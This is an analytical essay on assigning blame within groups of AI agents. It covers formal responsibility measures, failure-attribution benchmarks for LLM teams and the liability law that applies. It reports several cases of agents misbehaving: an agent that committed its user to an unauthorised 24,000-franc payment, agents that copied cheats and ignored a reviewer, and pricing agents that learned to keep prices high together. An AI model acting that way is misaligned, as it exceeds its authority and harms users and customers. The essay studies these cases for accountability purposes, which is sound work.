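An agent's degree of responsibility depends on the facts, including those the agent did not know. Its degree of *blame* is the degree of responsibility it should expect, given its beliefs before it acts. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

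Suppose an agent voting for the update thinks it equally likely that the other ten are split 5–5 and that they all favour it. Its yes vote would have degree 1 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, so its blame is

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/6 = 7/12

This calculation assumes that the agent knows what the update will do. If the agent had no idea that the update could damage the database, its blame would be zero. Chockler and Halpern note that it may be fairer to use the beliefs an agent ought to have had, as with a doctor who should have known a drug's side effects.

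Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what else the agent could have done and at what cost. They compare an action a with an alternative a′ by how much more likely a makes the bad outcome φ, according to the agent's beliefs:

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost more:

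blameworthiness = δ × [N − max(0, cost of a′ − cost of a)] / N

N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternative actions. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, δ is 1, but the cost can bring his blameworthiness close to zero.

An agent's blameworthiness also depends on which outcome is being considered. Suppose six people will die if the agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five of them will still die, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. Doing nothing gives the agent a δ of 0.8 for the sixth person's death and 0 for each of the other five.

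This formula brings back the difficulty about voting. An agent that is certain the other ten will vote yes believes its own vote makes no difference, so its δ is zero, whereas its blame according to Chockler and Halpern is 1/6. If all eleven agents are equally certain, none is blameworthy for an outcome they could easily have prevented together. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that Friedenberg and Halpern later extended blameworthiness to cooperating groups.

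Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness, so an agent can be blameworthy for a loss it did not intend. To determine intention, they ask whether the agent would still have acted as it did if its action had made no difference to the outcome. Ward and colleagues later defined intention in much the same way.

### Dividing a loss with the Shapley value

Sometimes an investigator wants shares that add up. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among n participants:

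βᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

A participant's Shapley value is the amount it adds on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. The calculation uses v(S), which is what a group S can achieve. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) applies this to agents that make a series of decisions together. It defines v(S) as how much better the team would have done if the members of S had acted as well as possible while everyone else behaved as they actually did.

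Suppose three robots fail to stop a crate from sliding down a ramp. Robot A controls a brake, and robots B and C each have a wedge. The crate would have stayed put if A had braked and at least one of the others had used its wedge, but none of them acted.

For the degree of responsibility, A becomes decisive if B acts, so k = 1. B becomes decisive if A acts, and so does C. All three have degree 1/2. For the Shapley value, let the robots start behaving well one at a time. There are six possible orders:

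| Order | Robot whose action saves the crate |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's share is therefore 4/6, and B and C get 1/6 each.

The answers differ because the degree of responsibility depends only on the nearest situation in which a robot is decisive, while the Shapley value counts all such situations. Each of the three robots is one change away from being decisive, so they have the same degree of responsibility. A has a larger Shapley value because C can replace B but nothing can replace A's brake, which makes A decisive more often. Shapley shares also have to add up to one crate, while the degrees of responsibility add up to 3/2. An engineer needs the degree of responsibility to find out which robots could nearly have prevented the accident, and something like the Shapley value to divide a repair bill.

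### When better behaviour earns more blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues show that dividing blame by the Shapley value can give an agent a bad incentive, because the agent may get less blame for an action that makes the group's result worse. Suppose two robots score 4 if both take the right lane, 1 if both take the left and 0 if they take different lanes. Robot 1 always goes left. If robot 2 goes left too, the pair falls 3 points short of the best score, and each robot's blame is 1.5. If robot 2 goes right, the pair falls 4 points short, but robot 2's blame is only 0.5, because robot 1 could have achieved the best score just by changing lanes.

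The same problem appeared in a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves for a penalty. The overriding agent could receive less Shapley blame by acting on an incorrect model of its partner than by acting on a correct one. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this problem while also distributing exactly the whole loss, treating interchangeable agents alike and assigning no blame to agents that make no difference.

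They therefore compare several methods. Under marginal contribution, each agent's blame equals what it could have gained by changing its behaviour alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every possible group of partners the same weight. Their own method, average participation, takes what each group could have gained, splits it among the members who ever make a difference, and averages the results.

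In one test, four agents all make the wrong choice, and at least m of them would have to switch to put things right. The formulas give these totals, where 1 is the whole loss:

| Agents that must switch (m) | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

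Marginal contribution applies the same "would it have happened anyway?" test, so it assigns no blame when preventing the outcome would have required two or more agents to act differently. Average participation never assigns more than the total loss, and it weakens the bad incentive, but it leaves most of the loss unassigned when the agents have to coordinate closely.

An investigator may also have to estimate from limited data how the agents behave. Using a single best estimate typically assigned too much blame to some agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues offer a cautious version that never gives an agent more blame than full knowledge would justify, but it assigns less blame overall.

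*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) proposes Shapley values for teams of language models. Calculating them takes a lot of compute, because ten agents form 1,024 possible groups (counting the empty one) and each group may need many runs. The version by Triantafyllou and colleagues also requires knowing how well an agent could have acted, which is hard to determine for a language model.

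### Finding the faulty step in a log

Developers usually have one failed run and want to know where it went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this problem, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents on tasks such as finding information across several websites. Software assembled the team for the task in 126 runs, and people designed the team in the other 58. Each run has a label for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and for the agent that made it.

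*AgenTracer* reports that the leading reasoning models of the time were generally less than 10 percent accurate at tracing failures. It also presents a small model trained on failures produced by replaying runs with changes or by inserting faults. That model found the exact step that caused the failure in 37 percent of runs by assembled teams and 21 percent of runs by designed teams.

Newer general models do better without special training. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests several by simply asking them to find the error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects what the model reads. It starts from the agent that produced the final answer and works backwards through handoffs and through numbers or phrases that recur in different agents' messages. It then gives the model these steps in detail and the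 rest in outline. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on a language model's internal activations as it reads 2,540 successful and failed runs.

| Study | Method | Assembled teams: agent / step | Designed teams: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Ask Claude Opus 5 | 67% / 51% | 82% / 36% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ask GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% / 52% | 68% / 36% |
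| Luo and colleagues | Select steps, then ask Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% / 52% | 66% / 33% |
| Jin and colleagues | Trained detector | not given / 45% | not given / 33% |

The best methods can often identify the responsible agent, but they miss the exact step about half the time in short logs and about two-thirds of the time in longer ones. Small differences between rows mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for designed teams appear to rest on only 28 runs, so a single run changes a percentage by 3.6 points, and those runs were shorter on average than the full set. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, which a developer may not have.

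Accuracy falls further as logs grow. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, the most accurate method Luo and colleagues tried found the exact step in 24 percent of runs and came within five steps in 36 percent. It used less than half as many tokens as giving the model the whole log. When they kept the same format but included every step in detail, exact-step accuracy fell to 21 percent, so part of the difficulty is finding the relevant messages among the rest.

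Models may also detect more errors than they report. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier (a probe) on the internal activations of small models. In runs by assembled teams, the probe on a 7-billion-parameter model found the faulty step 48 percent of the time, compared with at most 14 percent when the model was asked directly. But the probe was trained on labelled failures and the model was not, so the probe may partly have learned what errors in this benchmark tend to look like.

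### Scores that are too good

That worry is serious for benchmarks with artificial errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. The researchers made each one by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the label is certain. Jin and colleagues' detector found the right step in 91 percent of the benchmark's text runs after training on other runs from it.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that a method can score well without tracing anything. They built a classifier that reads the words of one step at a time, so it cannot compare what an agent did with what happened earlier. Two of the benchmark's eight text systems record agents' reasoning, and in those the classifier found 95 and 100 percent of the injected errors. In one of the two, a text-game agent called ALFAgent, the reasoning stops after the error, so picking the last step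 with reasoning is right 99.7 percent of the time.

Xu and Gao then trained language models on the ALFAgent labels. These models scored almost 100 percent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier found 66 percent of injected errors but only 20 percent of errors the agents had made themselves. GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the injected errors and 55 percent of the agents' own.

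Xu and Gao did not test Jin and colleagues' detector, so its score of 91 percent may partly reflect real tracing. Its scores of 33 and 45 percent on Who&When better indicate how it would do on an unfamiliar team, because it had trained on different runs.

A more direct approach is to change a step and run the team again. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, reruns everything after it, and holds the step responsible if any correction leads to success. Since agents behave partly at random, a rerun may succeed by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples the step from the same agent and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. The paper checks this method on artificial cases with known answers. Such reruns are practical for coding tasks but not when an agent has already done something that can't be undone, such as sending emails.

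The problem with the eleven voters remains even if a rerun is perfect. Suppose a researcher agent supplies a wrong figure and a programmer agent independently writes a faulty formula, and either mistake is enough to ruin the answer. Correcting only one still leaves the answer wrong, so neither is a decisive error by the benchmark's definition. Chockler and Halpern would give each mistake a degree of responsibility of 1/2. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly allows several steps to count as causes of one failure.

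### Failures without a faulty agent

A team can fail because of how people organised it. Suppose one agent reports distances in miles, another assumes kilometres, and nobody has the job of checking units. Each agent has followed its instructions. A method that must select one agent and one step will select one of these two agents, even though the developer should fix the problem by changing the instructions or adding a checker.

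Breakdowns in coordination and flaws in system design are common causes of failure. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a study called MAST sorted failures in more than 1,600 logs into 14 kinds and found these faults to be as harmful as errors by individual models. The task itself can also be at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and excluded 12 because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure.

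*Verifying the Verifiers* tests whether AI judges can tell an agent's failure from a defect in the programming task. The best judge, which could run the code and tests itself, had an agreement score of 0.83 with people, compared with 0.93 among the people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Weaker judges attributed failures to the task too often. Deciding between agent and task is a much coarser question than finding which step went wrong, which may be why the results are so much better.

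The formal theories can cover organisational faults only if the modeller includes them. In a structural model, "the developer assigned nobody to check units" can be a variable, and this fault has degree of responsibility 1 if a checker would have caught the mistake. The method of Triantafyllou and colleagues cannot find the fault when it takes the team's structure as given, because it compares what the agents did with the best they could have done within that structure. It therefore leaves out any loss that only a different structure would have prevented.

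Outcomes that no member could foresee cause a different problem. In the example of 1,000 agents and a server that crashes at 601 requests, each agent might reasonably believe that no more than 100 others are using the server. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/400 for the crash. But each is certain that its own request cannot cause a crash, so its blameworthiness is zero, and so is the total for all 1,000. Judging the agents by what they should have believed changes little if no information available to them showed how many others there were. Whoever launched all 1,000 knew the number, but does not appear as an agent in the log.

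## Moral and legal responsibility for what a group of AI agents does

The formulas for dividing blame can give every agent in a group a share of zero, as with the 1,000 agents that crashed a server, but someone still has to bear the cost of the crash. Moral philosophers ask whether anyone deserves blame for such a harm, while courts ask who must pay for it, and the answers can differ.

### When the blame falls short

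In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

A responsibility gap is a narrower idea. List adapts a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, on which there is a gap if:

1. something that can act, but that we do not treat as responsible, does X;
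2. nobody else is fully responsible for X;
3. an ordinary person who had done X would have been responsible for it.

The first condition excludes hurricanes, which cause damage but do not act. Harm caused by many people does not always leave a responsibility gap, since an investigator may find that ten officials were each badly at fault. There can also be a gap when only a few people were involved, if all of them were careful.

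List borrows Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap between the harm and the responsibility assigned for it.

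Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create responsibility gaps because their makers and operators cannot predict what the machines will do. List doubts that unpredictability alone is an excuse, with good reason, since releasing a machine that you know you cannot predict is itself a choice. But he accepts that a machine might cause harm even though its designers, owners, operators and regulators all did their jobs properly.

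List argues that companies and AI systems raise the same questions because both are goal-directed agents that are not human beings. List describes a company as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. One difference is that a company is made up of its members, whereas the designers of an AI system cause it to exist but are not part of it. A team of AI agents has both members that make it up and people outside it who designed it and switched it on.

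People can share responsibility for what a company or an AI system does if they knowingly carried out the action, authorised it, or designed the organisation or system. List argues that their shares may still add up to less responsibility than we would assign to a person who had done the same thing.

### Could a team answer for itself?

According to List, a responsible agent must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must also have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs for this, and it must control which option it takes. Something is not responsible merely because blaming it would close a gap in responsibility.

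In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups meet the conditions for being responsible, and that this supports holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law. For example, a company's ethics committee can examine a plan, and the managers can drop it if the committee objects.

A team of AI agents can have a reviewer too, but the other agents may ignore it, as some did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. Such a group can judge conduct but does not reliably act on its judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy cheats in those experiments, so an operator might change whether a team meets the first condition just by switching models.

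The knowledge condition is hard to apply when information is spread across agents, as in the team whose agents used different units of distance. We would blame a company for not having a procedure to catch such a mismatch. An AI team usually gets its procedures from a human developer, so the same criticism applies to the developer.

Control is the easiest condition to meet. Eleven agents that could have voted against an update had control over whether to install it, even if someone else could have shut them all down.

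A group also has to still exist if we are to hold it responsible. A company normally still has records and assets after an accident, but an AI team owns nothing, and its operator can delete it when its task ends. Pettit calls an organisation "conversable" if we can challenge its actions with reasons and it can answer. Language models now discuss reasons fluently, so AI seems closer to meeting this condition than it did when List wrote in 2021. But a team that can give a good justification when asked may not have acted on it.

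### Does blaming the machines protect people?

A common objection to holding AI systems responsible is that it lets the people behind them off. This can happen quite literally. Suppose a court could assign fault to a team of agents, and it divides responsibility for a $100,000 loss like this:

| | Share of fault | Can pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | 60% | No |
| The company that deployed them | 25% | Yes |
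| The company that developed them | 15% | Yes |

If each party owes only its own share, the victim recovers $40,000. If the two companies are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the full amount from either, and the companies can divide it between themselves. Assigning part of the blame to the agents reduces what the victim recovers unless someone with money has to cover the agents' share.

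List also says that nobody should escape liability by claiming that "the algorithm did it". List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it, with assets or insurance to back this up. Where neither condition can realistically be met, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm the system does even if they were not at fault.

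*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability fills a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This seems right about blame, since an insurer that agrees to pay for a crash does not become guilty of causing it. But the insurer's money can pay for a victim's medical care whether or not anyone is guilty.

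Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes on autonomous weapons, thinks it unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for actions the officer had no control over. This is a strong objection to punishing the officer, but a weaker objection to making a business pay for accidents, because the business chose to use the machines, profits from them and can buy insurance.

### Four routes to compensation

Suppose a warehouse uses two robots from different makers to carry a crate up a ramp. Each robot has passed its own tests. The front robot's wheels slip and it lets go, as its maker designed it to do in that situation. The rear robot's maker assumed that any partner would give a warning before letting go. The crate slides back and injures a visitor.

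To win a claim in *negligence*, the visitor must show that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury. The warehouse may well lose if it never tested the robots together, but it may not have been negligent if it tested them thoroughly and the accident was a freak combination of events.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a proposal to treat AI failures as foreseeable in general even when nobody could have foreseen the particular failure. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but notes that it does not determine how to divide the fault. AB 316, a California law of 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

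Under *product liability*, the visitor must show that a robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In the United States, a claim about defective design usually also involves showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Each maker may reply that its own robot was sound and that the other robot caused the injury.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this reply harder to make. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Two makers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively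 difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. It would therefore not apply if a group of trading agents lost a client's savings. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

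The third route treats the agents like *employees*. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant must show that the worker was an employee and acted wrongfully. Employment status depends largely on whether the employer controlled how the work was done.

A robot is not legally an employee, so courts would have to extend the rule. A referee of List's article suggested a way to do this without treating the robot as a moral agent. Negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard, so it might be enough that a machine acted unreasonably while advancing its deployer's purposes. In the crate example, the visitor could then argue that dropping a load without warning was unreasonable, regardless of the robot's internal states.

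*Concerted action* sounds closest to joint agency. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes a person liable for harm from another's wrong in three situations:

- the person acts with the other under a common design;
- the person knows that the other is breaching a duty and gives substantial help or encouragement;
- the person substantially helps to bring about the harm while breaching a duty of their own.

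These rules apply to people and companies. Even if the robots had a joint intention in the sense of Levesque and colleagues, that would not prove that their makers had a common design, because the makers may never have heard of each other. The third rule is more promising for the visitor because it requires no shared plan, but the visitor must prove that the maker breached a duty of its own.

### Using Bratman to read a log

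Yao's main proposal is to use Bratman's conditions for acting together to work out where a task went wrong. Yao denies that current AI systems meet these conditions, but the systems imitate cooperation well enough for users to rely on them as partners, and the conditions help identify where the imitation failed.

In one of Yao's cases, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His plan included going to Davos but not buying a sponsorship, so in Bratman's terms his subplans and the agent's did not mesh.

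Yao would have a court examine the log of the harmful step and ask four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the step? Did the agent have permission to take it? And did it do something risky, such as make a payment, without asking for confirmation? The answers determine which body of law applies:

| What the log shows | Closest legal comparison | Who is mainly liable |
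|---|---|---|
| The agent chose an unauthorised means to the user's goal | An independent contractor who chooses how to do a job | Developer or deployer, unless the user knowingly approved the means |
| The agent replaced the user's goal with another | An employee who abandons the job for private ends | Developer, under strict product liability |
| A professional relied on the agent's false advice | Negligent misrepresentation and malpractice | Developer if the interface hid the uncertainty, the professional if it did not |

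The comparisons with contractors and employees explain better why a user might not be liable than why a developer should be. A human contractor who chooses a careless method is normally liable, and an employee who abandons the job is responsible for what happens next. An AI agent cannot pay, so Yao transfers the liability to the company that built or deployed it without adequate safeguards. That may be good policy, but it depends on an argument about product design that neither comparison provides.

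The contractor comparison could also reward users for supervising less, because a user who gives a vague order and stops watching has less control over the means. Yao partly answers this by saying that users who knowingly grant sweeping powers may share the fault.

Yao also proposes a standard for developers. An agent should ask before high-risk actions, disclose its uncertainty, regularly check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that are hard to tamper with. A court could hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging, which matters because the likely defendant often holds the main evidence.

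The framework deals mostly with one person and one agent, and Yao expects logs to become more complicated when agents delegate to other agents. The experiments on tracing failures support that concern. If a court had to determine when a team of fifty agents departed from its instructions, it would often be wrong. Requiring confirmation before high-risk actions is more practical, because an investigator doesn't have to reconstruct the whole chain of events to check whether an action was confirmed.

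### What counts as an agreement on prices?

Competition law already has to decide when businesses have acted together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American statute of 1890, applies only if there is some form of agreement between them. Courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Two hotels charging the same price is not enough to prove an agreement, because each may be responding to the same market.

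Most cartels leave no written contract, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. A claimant must show parallel conduct and additional signs of an agreement, called plus factors. These include a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense if the business were competing, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as a sudden shared change of practice.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit applied these rules to software. Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the hotels fixed room prices through a program called Rainmaker. According to their complaint, each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker private data on its prices and occupancy. The program combined the hotels' data and sent a recommended price straight into each hotel's system. Hotels could override the recommendation but accepted it 90 percent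 of the time.

According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them. This would be odd for competing casinos, because an empty room also means one fewer guest gambling.

Lawyers picture such a scheme as a wheel. The software company is the hub, its contracts with the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. The trial court dismissed the case because it found no agreement among the hotels. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reversed. It relied partly on the allegation that each hotel knew the recommendations used its competitors' private data and knew that the competitors knew this. These are the first two levels of common knowledge, and the court did not require any higher levels.

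The judges also quoted a test from a former head of the Federal Trade Commission: if a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. They noted that the complaint describes Rainmaker as a single decision-maker for most of the market. That resembles a group agent, but the court did not need to decide whether the software intended anything, because the defendants are the hotels and the software company, and the question is what they agreed to.

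The court decided only that the case can proceed. It assumed the allegations were true, and the guests still have to prove them.

In August 2025, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*, the court held that it was not enough to allege that several competitors had bought the same service and that prices then rose. The Supreme Court declined to review *Gibson* on 20 April 2026, three months before the Atlantic City ruling. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two decisions. The conflict may be limited, since the Ninth Circuit focused on the effect of the hotels' separate licences, while Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing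 Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* describes the Atlantic City ruling as the first by an appeals court to directly address the wheel theory for pricing software.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Responsibility is harder to assign when no hub connects the agents. Suppose two hotels each run their own pricing agent, and the agents see only public prices. Each hotel earns 10 a night if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 and its rival earns 2.

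For a single night, the low price is always better. But suppose that, through trial and error, each agent has learned that its rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price from then on. Let d be the weight that an agent gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

10/(1 − d) ≥ 14 + 6d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. Agents that care enough about the future will both keep prices high. Neither has sent a message or made a promise, and their owners may know only that profits are up.

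This probably isn't an agreement under the Sherman Act. The Third Circuit acknowledges that a few large firms can keep prices high just by watching one another, and American courts do not treat this alone as a conspiracy. It isn't clearly a case of shared intention on philosophical accounts either. Each agent tries to maximise its own hotel's profit and would undercut its rival if the rival would not retaliate, so neither needs to intend that they keep prices high together.

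An auditor could test what keeps pricing agents' prices high by giving one agent a simulated rival that never responds to price cuts. If the agent immediately undercuts the rival, the threat of retaliation was keeping the price high. But a human manager who feared a price war would behave the same way, and lawfully, so the test can show what kept prices high without showing that anyone broke the law.

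Recent American statutes mostly target shared software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into adopting its recommendations, and it makes it easier to bring a case to court. New York passed a law in 2025 against landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendations of software that coordinates between them. Under such a rule, a claimant can focus on how the landlords used the software rather than look for a promise between them. But two hotels with separate agents would probably fall outside California's definition because they do not use a common algorithm.

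European Union law prohibits not only agreements but also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of an online booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts, and the system then applied the cap. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless, for example, they had publicly distanced themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm under a company's control to an employee, so the company cannot avoid liability by blaming the algorithm. But the law still allows companies to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, so the two hotels might escape liability in Europe too.

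### Singapore's guidance on agents that interact

Singapore's government has addressed groups of agents more directly. In January 2026 it launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. The current version dates from May and was updated in June. The framework offers guidance to organisations and does not create a new right to sue.

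The May version added a section on risks from several agents. Agents may interpret a user's request differently and work towards different goals. They may also pursue conflicting goals, as when a support agent offers refunds that a revenue agent blocks. In another example, pricing agents at different organisations observe one another's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to collude. According to the section, testing each agent individually cannot predict everything a group will do.

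Under IMDA's general principle, organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do. IMDA recommends allocating duties in advance among managers, product teams, security staff and users, and clarifying in contracts what outside suppliers must do. At PwC Singapore, for example, three agents draft parts of internal reports. One person or team is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, another assesses the risks, another maintains the system, and a human reviewer approves each draft.

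This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands because it assigns the duties before anything goes wrong. It works less well between organisations. The principle makes each of the two hotels accountable for its own agent's prices, but those prices may be lawful. IMDA acknowledges that organisations find it harder to test for problems when their agents interact with systems they cannot inspect.

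### Group intent or deployer liability

Lawmakers could extend the concept of intent to groups of machines, or they could make deployers answerable whatever the group intended.

The case for extending intent to teams of AI agents is that some legal rules depend on intent. If a team of agents developed a plan to defraud customers that no person had thought of, a court that considered only human intent might find no fraud. Treating the team as the wrongdoer would describe what happened more accurately. But the court would first have to establish that the team had an intention, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. Even then, the defendant would have no money and might no longer exist. The extension would also probably not cover the two hotel agents, which harm customers without sharing an intention.

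Holding deployers responsible avoids these difficulties. The injured visitor would not have to show what the robots expected of each other, and the warehouse operator would have a reason to test the robots together. However, careful deployers would sometimes pay for accidents they could not have prevented, which may discourage useful applications. Insurance can spread that cost, and deployers could recover part of it from developers whose products were defective.

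Evidence of a group's intentions would still be useful under this approach. If tests show that a team keeps pursuing an aim nobody gave it, a deployer who has seen the results cannot claim the harm was unforeseeable. The team's apparent intention would then help prove the deployer's negligence, and the court would not need to decide whether the intention was real.

Deployer liability is less effective when the agents belong to many deployers. If one company launches all 1,000 agents that crash a server, it is the obvious defendant. But if 1,000 companies launch one agent each, every company can truthfully say that its request was harmless and that it didn't know about the others. The companies have no common design, and suing each for a thousandth of the damage would cost the server's owner more than the owner would recover. Rules that apply before the harm, such as a limit on requests or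 a compulsory insurance fund, would help the owner more than a finding about what the 1,000 agents intended.
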